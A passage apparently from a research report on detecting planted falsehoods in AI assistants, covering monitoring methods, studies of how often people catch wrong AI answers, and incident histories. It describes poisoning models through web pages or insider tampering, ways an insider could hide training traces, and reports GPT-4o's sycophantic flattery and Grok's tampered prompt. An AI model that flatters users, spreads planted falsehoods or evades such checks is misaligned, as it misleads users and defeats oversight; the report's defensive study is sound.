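| Ordinary error | 20,000 | 18,400 |
| Correct | 979,990 | 49,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 67,400 |

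The screen works as well as before, but its precision has fallen to 27%, and only one flag in about 7,500 concerns the planted falsehood. Reviewing a day's flags at two minutes each would take about 2,250 hours.

The developer could group the flags by claim and check each claim once. That would help because the nine simvastatin flags all concern the same claim, while many ordinary errors are scattered across different claims. But a gap in the graph also produces the same false alarm repeatedly, so the planted claim would not necessarily stand out.

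### Comparing one version with another

A change in the model is sometimes easier to detect than the falsehood it introduced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a check that an outside customer can run. The customer sends the letter "x" and asks for a one-token reply, along with the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the customer repeats the request and compares the averages with earlier ones. To judge whether a difference could be chance, software repeatedly shuffles the old and new results into two random groups and counts how often those groups differ by at least as much.

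The letter has nothing to do with simvastatin, but the method still works because further training usually shifts nearly all the weights a little, which affects answers on every subject. Chauvin and colleagues tested it on 290 altered versions of five models and compared it with two older methods. The middle column below gives the probability that a method scores a changed model as more different than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

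| Method | Chance of ranking the changed model higher | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of short written answers | 0.670 | $146 |

In some cases the new method detected a single step of further training. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a kind of training that needs less computing power because it adds a small set of new weights instead of adjusting all the old ones. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA to plant their falsehoods, although their training was much longer than the training in this test. Many services also don't provide the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the working connections they identified on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses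 the same problem for a customer without special access, and includes altered system prompts among the changes to detect.

An alarm from such a check shows that something has changed, but not which fact or why. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services every hour for over four months. For six of the providers, they recorded 36 likely changes in about 31 years of combined tracking, or slightly more than one per service per year. New hardware or a software update can cause such a change. An outsider can't easily distinguish these changes from tampering, but the developer has a list of its own updates, so an alarm on a day without an update would deserve investigation. The check would not detect a falsehood that the model had learned before monitoring began.

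A developer who has the weights from before and after a model's latest training can learn more. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to find out what that training was about. The method compares the two versions' internal activity on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, then translates the average difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary".

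An AI investigator that could see these results was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than investigators that could only chat with the models. It didn't always find the falsehood itself. In the baking case, it concluded only that the training was about technical cooking, which scored three out of five. That would still help a developer, who could then check the model's baking advice.

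Each of the 33 models in this study had been trained on one narrow subject, and 20 of them had planted false facts. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. A few hundred false pages in a web crawl of billions would already be mixed with ordinary text. An insider who controlled the training could also try to hide the trace by penalising any change on ordinary prompts. Hughes and colleagues found that some attacks on tone still worked under this penalty, but that it mostly prevented attacks on refusal and ruined a model with eight billion weights.

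### Fixed questions and rival assistants

The most direct check for a falsehood that needs no trigger is to ask about as many facts as possible. A list of 2,000 medicines contains about two million pairs, and a developer could have software ask about every one. That is fewer prompts than the 3.6 million in one of Hughes and colleagues' trigger searches. The developer would need a trusted answer for each pair and would have to test the complete public system, including its system prompt and web search.

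Such a test would also find many ordinary errors. Artsi and colleagues describe a comparison on real patients' medication lists in which established drug-checking systems identified 280 clinically relevant interactions and GPT-4, an older model, identified 80. If the developer runs the same questions on every release, it can concentrate on answers that used to be right. However, an attacker who knew the questions could corrupt a fact they don't cover. Choosing questions at random avoids this, but an audit would need a great many of them to have a good chance of testing one corrupted fact.

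The result of a test also depends on the form of the question. Tian and Rizoiu found that some models wrote a false capital while giving the true one a higher probability, but none wrote the true capital while giving a false one a higher probability. Passing a test that compares probabilities is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer truthfully, while failing one is good evidence that it will say something false.

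Comparing rival assistants doesn't require an answer key. If one assistant lists the two drugs as safe together and three others list them as unsafe, a pharmacist can look at that pair first. This should work well against an insider who has tampered with one company's system, but it works less well against false web pages, because the companies collect many of the same pages. Search can also spread an error across assistants, as when ChatGPT and Google both repeated the invented hot-dog ranking. Ordinary errors add to the work, as they did for the screen. Two assistants that each got 2% of answers wrong, independently, would disagree on nearly 80,000 of the two million pairs.

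### Checking that nothing has been altered

Cryptography offers a much more certain check against tampering. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint when the hash is a modern one. When the developer approves a model, it records the fingerprint and signs it with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can substitute a different fingerprint. Each server then recomputes the fingerprint before loading the file and checks that it matches the signed one. The developer can also fingerprint the system prompt and the serving software.

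The fingerprint check needs no information about the falsehood and raises almost no false alarms, since an approved file always gives the same result. It would catch a LoRA update or an edit to a single fact, provided every file the server loads is on the list. It can't catch changes made before approval. A model that learned the simvastatin claim from the web has a valid fingerprint, and so does one that an insider altered before it was signed. An insider with the right to approve changes could also sign the altered version.

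Outsiders can run this check only on models they can download. If an assistant runs on a company's own servers, they have to trust the company or monitor the assistant from outside for changes, as Chauvin and colleagues did. Fixed fingerprints also don't work for web pages the assistant looks up, because legitimate pages change all the time.

Keeping the approved copy also makes repair easier, because the developer can restore it without working out which facts the attacker changed. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* finds that edits to the weights are hard to reverse without the original model.

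### Tracing a falsehood to its source

Once somebody reports the simvastatin answer, the developer can search the training data for its source. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that does part of this while the user waits. It takes an answer from OLMo, a model with public training data, and finds passages that appear word for word in the several trillion tokens of training text. The system needs the complete training data, so for most commercial assistants only the developer could run it.

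An exact match between a page and an answer doesn't prove that the page caused the answer, and a model often rephrases what it has learned. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested methods for finding the document that supports an answer even when the wording differs. They trained nine models on an invented encyclopaedia, so they knew where each fact came from. Their best method, a program trained to match answers with sources, put the right document in its top ten about 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the best ordinary text search.

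Detection would be harder in real training data, which contains far more documents, including true pages about the same drugs and pages that quote the false claim to refute it. Researchers can study these complications separately by using invented facts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) sets out tests that vary how many documents state each fact and add an equal number of documents with similar wording but different content.

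A developer tracing a planted falsehood doesn't need to find every source, since a few pages with the same false sentence could be enough to reveal a common author or date. If the search finds nothing, the false answer may be an ordinary error, or someone may have altered the system after training. The obvious next step would then be to compare the fingerprints of the weights and instructions with the approved ones.

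## Whether users, students and teachers notice wrong answers

If the developer's own checks miss the false simvastatin answer, it will be discovered only if somebody reads it and realises that it is wrong. People usually ask an assistant a question because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to judge the reply. Several research teams have shown people false text or bad advice and counted how many noticed.

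### Readers and hoax articles

After studying Wikipedia hoaxes, Kumar and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers could spot them. They chose 64 hoaxes that had lasted at least a month and paired each with five genuine articles of similar length and layout. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to pick the hoax in each of the 320 pairs from the text alone, without searching the web. Ten people judged each pair.

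Readers were right in 66% of the 3,200 judgments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If readers guessed whenever they didn't recognise the hoax, they recognised it only about 32% of the time and guessed correctly in half of the other 68%. The researchers' hoax-detecting program, which could also use evidence from outside the text, scored 86% on the same pairs.

Good formatting misled the readers. They tended to suspect the shorter article and the one with fewer links, although the hoax was usually longer. The hardest third of the hoaxes to spot were typically about 2.7 times as long as the easiest third. In 69% of judgments, readers mistook the article on DXMM, a real Philippine radio station, for the hoax. That article was very short, had no links and described the station in clumsy English. Content also mattered. Nearly everyone spotted "Burger King Stunners", but readers identified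 "TV5 (Malaysia)" in only a third of judgments.

A neatly written answer from an assistant may still be wrong, and labelling text as AI-written doesn't seem to make people more wary. Bayer describes a 2023 experiment in which 606 people rated text from ChatGPT as clearer than text from Wikipedia and no less credible, even when they knew which was which. The text covered familiar subjects such as Canada and the Academy Awards, and the researchers found no major mistakes in it, so the participants had little reason to be suspicious.

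The readers in Kumar and colleagues' study had a large advantage over users of an assistant because they knew that one of the two articles was false.

### Learners with a faulty chatbot

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested something much closer to factual corruption. The researchers built a chatbot for people learning introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic being studied. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, also had an online textbook and a search engine. Every answer had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for using it, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025).

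On average, a learner had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors. The study was quasi-experimental (the researchers did not assign people to groups purely at random), but differences other than the chatbot's errors would have to be very large to explain that gap.

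Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew. That is sensible for an expert, but a beginner often knows too little to notice a conflict. Some beginners also assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors, while non-native English speakers and people who had seldom used chatbots reported fewer. The errors lowered practice scores most among participants who started with little knowledge of statistics.

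At a reporting rate of 15%, ten learners who met the same error and acted independently would have an 80% chance of producing at least one report, so a falsehood in a popular assistant would come to light very quickly. But the learners in the study were told to look for problems, were paid for finding them, and had the textbook open beside the chatbot. Someone at home asking an assistant about two medicines has none of this, and a falsehood about drugs may be harder to recognise than one about statistics.

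Changing how the chatbot answered helped a little. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that shorter answers made learners better at catching logical errors, but no more likely to consult other material. Expressing uncertainty in every answer doesn't show users which ones to doubt, but it did reduce the number of people who adopted the chatbot's wrong answers. Its effect on their learning was mixed.

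Learners notice when a tutor is wrong all the time. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 people 12 maths problems and randomly assigned them to receive feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or no feedback. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate people thought it was, and those who already knew more maths were better at recognising bad feedback. People whose feedback was always wrong took longer and felt more confused, yet they still learned more than people who got none. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that they saw the mistakes and so thought harder about the problems. Users of an assistant with one planted falsehood among millions of sound answers would not see frequent errors that could make them wary.

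Even students who know that an answer contains errors can fail to find them. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 engineering students examined ChatGPT's solution to an electrical power problem. The solution contained three ordinary errors. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one, and seven found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%. One student solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and didn't know how to proceed. Solving a problem independently is normally a good check, but it fails when the person and the assistant make the same mistake.

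There is little good data on children. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a system that secretly gave pupils false but fluent replies while they built their own chatbots. The false replies appeared when a pupil's instructions were weak and stopped when the instructions improved. This is a reasonable way to teach pupils about unreliable answers, but it would measure detection poorly because the pupils who wrote the weakest instructions would also see the most errors.

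### Teachers checking an AI's work

Teachers might protect a whole class by catching a falsehood before any pupil reads it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested 12 people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan. They first scored 12 teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and said how much they agreed. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale.

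The raters tended to agree less with the altered scores. A randomly chosen score from the 26 altered ones in the analysis had about a 77% chance of drawing lower agreement than a randomly chosen sound score, compared with 50% for guessing. That is well short of reliable detection, although conditions favoured the raters. The researchers told them that the assistant could be wrong and asked them to verify its scores. They also kept only alterations that a rater could check against the video without outside knowledge. More than a quarter of all the scores shown were altered, so anyone who checked a few at random would soon have found one. However, how well a video explains something is partly a matter of opinion, and a teacher who hesitates to overrule a score might not hesitate to correct a wrong date.

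In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised an AI that drafted messages to pupils in British classrooms. The tutors identified factual errors in only five of 3,617 drafts. In one, the AI gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor corrected it to 3. The low count is encouraging about ordinary errors in school maths, where a tutor can quickly see what the answer should be. It doesn't give a detection rate, because the tutors who supervised the drafts also counted the errors, so the total leaves out any mistake they missed.

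Nobody seems to have measured how often schoolteachers catch a plausible factual error in an AI-written worksheet or lesson plan, although that is the most important rate to know here. It probably varies a lot by subject. A biology teacher would notice a spleen on the wrong side of the body, but might pass on a false date without checking it when covering a history lesson.

### Doctors given wrong advice

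Medicine has the most experiments of this kind. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically. About 70% of them consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

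Doctors who received sound suggestions put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors who received flawed suggestions in half of their cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. The loss on the flawed cases alone was probably about twice as large. Doctors evidently still made many errors after the course.

Some doctors who give a wrong diagnosis after bad AI advice would have got the case wrong anyway, so the error doesn't prove that they failed to notice the bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded each doctor's answer before showing the AI's. Their 46 participants, all working in dermatology, made 736 decisions. In 48 decisions the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the correct answer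 in 31 of them (64.6%).

Citations made a large difference. The AI gave sources for its answers, and each doctor judged whether they supported what it said.

| Doctor's view of the AI's citations | Cases where the doctor was right and the AI wrong | Doctor kept the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the AI's answer | 25 | 23 (92.0%) |
| At least one supported it | 23 | 8 (34.8%) |

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously. The result is still a warning about retrieval. A link helps readers detect a wrong answer if the linked page contradicts it, but a page written by an attacker would appear to confirm it.

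The doctors in this study had good reason to listen to the AI, because it raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones. People will keep trusting an assistant they find useful, and a corrupted assistant that worked normally on every other subject would be just as useful.

An experiment with 27 radiologists shows how quickly such trust can build. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

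| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggested rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists still gave a wrong rating more than half the time. These ratings are a matter of judgment, and the radiologists got about a fifth of them wrong even when the suggestion was correct. A drug label leaves less room for doubt, but someone has to check it.

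When a doctor and an AI make the same error, the AI is not always the cause. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. The matches with hidden suggestions were mistakes the doctor and the AI made independently, though the cases were deliberately difficult. Such errors are hard to catch because doctors would make them too. An attacker's falsehood may not be one a doctor would make, which gives experts a better chance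 of catching it.

Pathologists resisted wrong advice much more successfully in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists adopted the wrong prediction and lost accuracy, under the trial's strict definition, in only 12 of those 120 (at most 10%). They probably did well because they were examining the tissue themselves and could compare the prediction with what they saw.

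Something similar happens when doctors correct a draft about their own patient. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports one AI draft that mentioned a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of six doctors deleted both, and the least experienced left them in. A review of medical transcription, *For the record*, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to realise that something is missing. By this reasoning, if an assistant stopped mentioning the simvastatin interaction, people might take longer to notice than if it called the combination safe.

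Other studies found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. Clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which tested people reading X-ray images, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students. This variation would be expected if detection depends mainly on what else the reader can use to judge the answer.

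### From noticing to reporting

Someone who notices an error must still tell the developer, or the assistant will keep repeating it. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), which separates these steps, participants read AI-written text with planted faults and could ask for changes. They said they had noticed or suspected a problem in 59% to 68% of the faulty responses, depending on the version of the system, but named the actual fault in only 30% to 38%.

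Asking for changes was part of the task, but when participants said they had definitely noticed the fault, they named it in their request only 72% of the time. In 24% of such cases they agreed with the faulty paragraph anyway. Clarifying questions may make users less careful. One version of the system asked such questions before it wrote, and participants named 23% of the faults connected with those questions, compared with 37% of the others. A medical assistant that first asks about a patient's age and other medicines might have the same effect.

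Effort also discourages correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to fix wrong ones if this took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A thumbs-down takes one click, but a useful report about simvastatin has to say what is wrong and preferably cite the drug's label.

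Many users complain to the assistant instead. According to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), the assistant may then repeat the error, or apologise and appear to accept the correction. An apology can make a student feel the matter is settled, but the next person to ask will get the same false answer. The complaint doesn't help the developer unless somebody searches the conversation logs for such exchanges.

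Errors can go unrecorded even when an organisation wants to hear about them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a hospital trial in which 31 doctors used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The software drafted 7,545 notes over two months, and the doctors completed a safety survey on 356 of them, or 4.7%. Busy doctors may not have been required to complete more surveys, so this rate is a poor measure of their willingness to report errors. But if a doctor deleted an invented allergy from one of the other 7,189 notes, the survey would not have recorded it. The software's supplier could at least see how much text the doctors had changed, whereas a chatbot's developer usually has only the conversation, with no edited draft to compare.

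### What people say and what logs record

Surveys show that people catch some AI errors. The surveys can't measure what share they catch, because nobody can report an error they missed. In *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026), 84% of respondents said they had received incorrect or confusing answers. In a staff survey in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, almost half of respondents reported invented material in AI-drafted notes, including medicines and allergies that nobody had discussed.

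People's own judgments of how well they notice errors are little better as evidence. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) surveyed 18 students on a course that encouraged them to learn with AI. Seven said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI explanation was wrong, which suggests that the other 11 thought they usually could. Only a test with known errors would show whether they were right. In one such test, fewer than half of the engineering students found all three mistakes.

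Anthropic's *AI fluency index* looked for signs of checking in conversations with Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index* reports that the sample was nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, of which 12.3% produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more detailed instructions in those conversations than in others, but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

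The Decoder takes this to mean that people check polished work less. That fits with the readers who trusted well-formatted hoaxes, but Anthropic can't see checks made outside the conversation, such as running a program to see if it works or opening a drug label in another window. People may well do more of this when Claude has made them something to use. Artifact conversations also differ from others in what the user wanted, so the polish may not be the cause of any drop in checking.

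There are few good public figures on how often people open the sources an assistant cites, or how often they report an answer they recognise as false. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study looked at every citation because the study required it. The companies that run assistants could count clicks on links and on the thumbs-down button, but to turn these counts into a detection rate, they would also need to know which answers were false.

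### Whether experts protect everyone else

A few experts might catch a falsehood on behalf of everyone else, and experiments suggest that knowledge helps. Experienced radiologists were less easily misled than beginners, and learners who knew more maths were better at recognising bad feedback. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 trainees in breast imaging, the odds of being misled were about a tenth as high among the more senior trainees, though the researchers want larger studies to confirm this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar association for military training, with West Point cadets switching to an AI's wrong advice 3.9% of the time and members of the American public 9.0%.

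Experts can make up a large share of the people who notice an error even when they are a small share of users. Suppose 10,000 people ask the corrupted assistant about simvastatin and clarithromycin, and 100 of them are pharmacists. If 90% of the pharmacists and 1% of everyone else recognise the error, 90 pharmacists and 99 other people will notice it.

But the example assumes that pharmacists ask a chatbot, even though they have professional references for such questions. If only five of the 10,000 were pharmacists, they would add four or five people to the number who notice. The experiments with doctors don't show how often experts ask such questions, because the researchers chose the questions. The most useful missing figure is the share of people who already know the answer when they ask an assistant about a given fact, and it would have to come from real conversations.

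Experts are also likely to see the effects of a wrong answer without learning that it came from the assistant. A patient who has read that two medicines are safe together may still have to collect them from a pharmacist, who may well refuse to supply both. The refusal protects the patient, but the pharmacist does not learn of the assistant's error unless the patient mentions it. Similarly, a teacher who marks a wrong answer in an essay may assume that the pupil misremembered.

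Experts who see the false answer may not report it. They don't need the correction themselves, and if they have used assistants for a while, they have seen plenty of ordinary errors. A pharmacist, for example, might just close the window and go back to work. This also limits what better user training could achieve, because teaching people to be sceptical of assistants makes them more likely to ignore a false answer but not necessarily to report it.

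### Errors that show up in use

People can notice some wrong answers without being experts, because the answers fail when somebody tries to use them. *When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?* (2026) studied teachers who used AI to make pictures containing a particular number of objects. Two of 93 pictures had the wrong number when teachers could correct the finished picture, compared with 47 of 117 when they could intervene only during generation. Anyone can count the apples in a picture, so the teachers could see the error and needed only a way to fix it.

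If an assistant gives a programmer the wrong name for a command, the program stops with an error message within seconds. Every programmer who tries the command sees the same error, and many will search for the message or complain about it in public. If the assistant is wrong about which security setting is safe, there is no error message, and the program runs normally until someone attacks it.

A recipe is somewhere in between. If an assistant had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F, as one of Slocum and colleagues' models did, many of its users would soon burn their cakes. They would know that something had gone wrong, but they might blame the oven or the tin, turn the heat down next time and never suspect the assistant. Cooks who compared the recipe with another would find the error, and there would probably be enough of them, because the failure is quick and happens to nearly everybody.

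The simvastatin answer has almost none of these advantages. The few people who developed muscle pain would feel it some time after the conversation, and muscle pain has many causes that are more common.

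## Incidents and error rates in deployed assistants

Companies that run large assistants sometimes publish dated accounts of their failures. Most of these failures were accidents, and none involved an assistant that worked normally except for one false fact. But the accounts show how quickly developers discover that a widely used product of their own has changed. Discovery took from hours to about a month, depending largely on how obvious the change was.

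### Changes that anyone could see

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the release on Friday, watched user feedback over the weekend, and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI made a public statement late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025).

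OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good. The company had also compared the new model with the old one among users, and the small number who were given the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

User ratings were a poor guide because people tend to approve of answers that please them. Users could approve of the simvastatin answer for the same reason, since someone who has just come home with an antibiotic would probably rather read that it is safe with their usual medicine than that they must ring the pharmacy.

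The other conspicuous case was deliberate. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions of Grok, xAI's assistant on the social network X. For a few hours that day, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one from a baseball podcast about a player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports. The next day, xAI said it had reversed an unauthorised change that bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

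This confirmed case of tampering with a major assistant came to light within hours because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, many readers would have mistaken the result for an ordinary bad answer.

Confirming the tampering did not show which answers it had affected. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible. xAI had also blamed an incident in February on an unauthorised change. After the May incident, it published Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can now look for such changes.

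### Faults that reached only some users

In August 2025, Claude users began to complain that its answers had gotten worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem first looked like normal variation in performance but came from three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

One bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer conversations. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software that chooses each next word discard the most likely one. With this third bug, the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

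The routing bug started on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic shared work among its servers raised that rate, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September. The bug had therefore run undiagnosed for 24 days at the low rate, but lasted only six more after the rate rose. The other two bugs began in late August and also drew attention to the problem, so the higher rate may not explain all of the difference.

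*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives several reasons for the delay. Anthropic's tests weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. Each bug caused different symptoms on different equipment, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic had no clear way to link them to that day's server change.

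A planted falsehood would be easier to diagnose in that everyone who complained would describe the same mistake. But far fewer people would encounter it, because 0.8% of a popular assistant's requests is a large number, and hardly any requests would be about clarithromycin and simvastatin. Noticing the falsehood would also take medical knowledge, whereas any reader could see that a Thai character didn't belong in an English sentence.

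Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in 2026 about Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to three changes. On 4 March the company made the model reason less by default so that it would respond faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning after a long pause, which made the model forgetful. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse.

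Anthropic had started investigating in early March, but found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by the company's staff had all failed to catch the memory bug. Two unrelated experiments then helped hide it, and finding the cause took more than a week.

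The harmful instruction was two sentences long and had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found its effect by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A false sentence about a drug would probably have passed the wider set too.

| Fault | Start | First public notice | Developer's confirmation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
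| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | User reports within days | 27 April internally, 29 April publicly | 27 to 29 April |
| Grok's instructions | 14 May 2025 | Same day | 15 May | By 15 May |
| Claude, misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | User reports in August | 9 September | Fixed 4 September, in place everywhere by 18 September |
| Claude, stray characters | 25 August 2025 | User reports in August and September | 2 September internally, 17 September publicly | 2 September |
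| Claude, faulty choice of words | 25 August 2025 | User reports in August and September | 9 September for the first models | 4 to 12 September |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Soon afterwards | April | 7 April |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Among the complaints already arriving | April | 10 April |
| Claude Code, length limit | 16 April 2026 | Among the complaints already arriving | April | 20 April |

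Anthropic published the confirmation of 9 September in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public notices. In that notice, it thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate the bugs, and it thanked users again in 2026. In both years, the repair depended on people who saw something wrong and described it precisely.

Better AI reviewers may shorten these delays. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty Claude Code changes. Opus 4.7 found the memory bug when it had the surrounding code, while the older Opus 4.6 missed it. Reviewing code this way would help against an insider who altered the software, but not against a falsehood that a model had learned from a web page.

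### Falsehoods placed on the web

The best-known attempt to influence assistants from outside is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and sympathetic commentators. The American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people. The campaign had been running for more than a year by then, since the English-language site had been growing since 2023.

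In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard attributed this mainly to retrieval, writing that the network was "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots (quoted in Meduza, 2025).

Academic researchers then got a much lower figure. From Manchester and Bern, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims. 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

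The online journal Riddle argues that the two results don't contradict each other. The academics ran each question four times on different computers and published their method, while NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its own. More importantly, the chatbots in the academic study drew on pro-Kremlin sites more often when a question had received little coverage elsewhere. A test with many obscure claims would therefore produce a higher rate than one with familiar claims.

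This matters more for planted falsehoods than the average does, because an attacker can choose a subject on which the assistant will find few other pages. The simvastatin claim would be a poor choice for an attack through retrieval, since a search for the two drugs would also return official warnings.

NewsGuard's wider tests cover false claims in the news from many sources. The Decoder reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, their refusal rate fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to fewer refusals and web access.

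The doubling overstates how much less reliable the answers became. Assuming every reply repeated the false claim, corrected it or refused to answer, the chatbots answered 69% of the questions in 2024, and 26% of those answers were false. A year later they answered every question, and 35% of the answers were false. Corrections also rose, from 51% to 65% of all replies.

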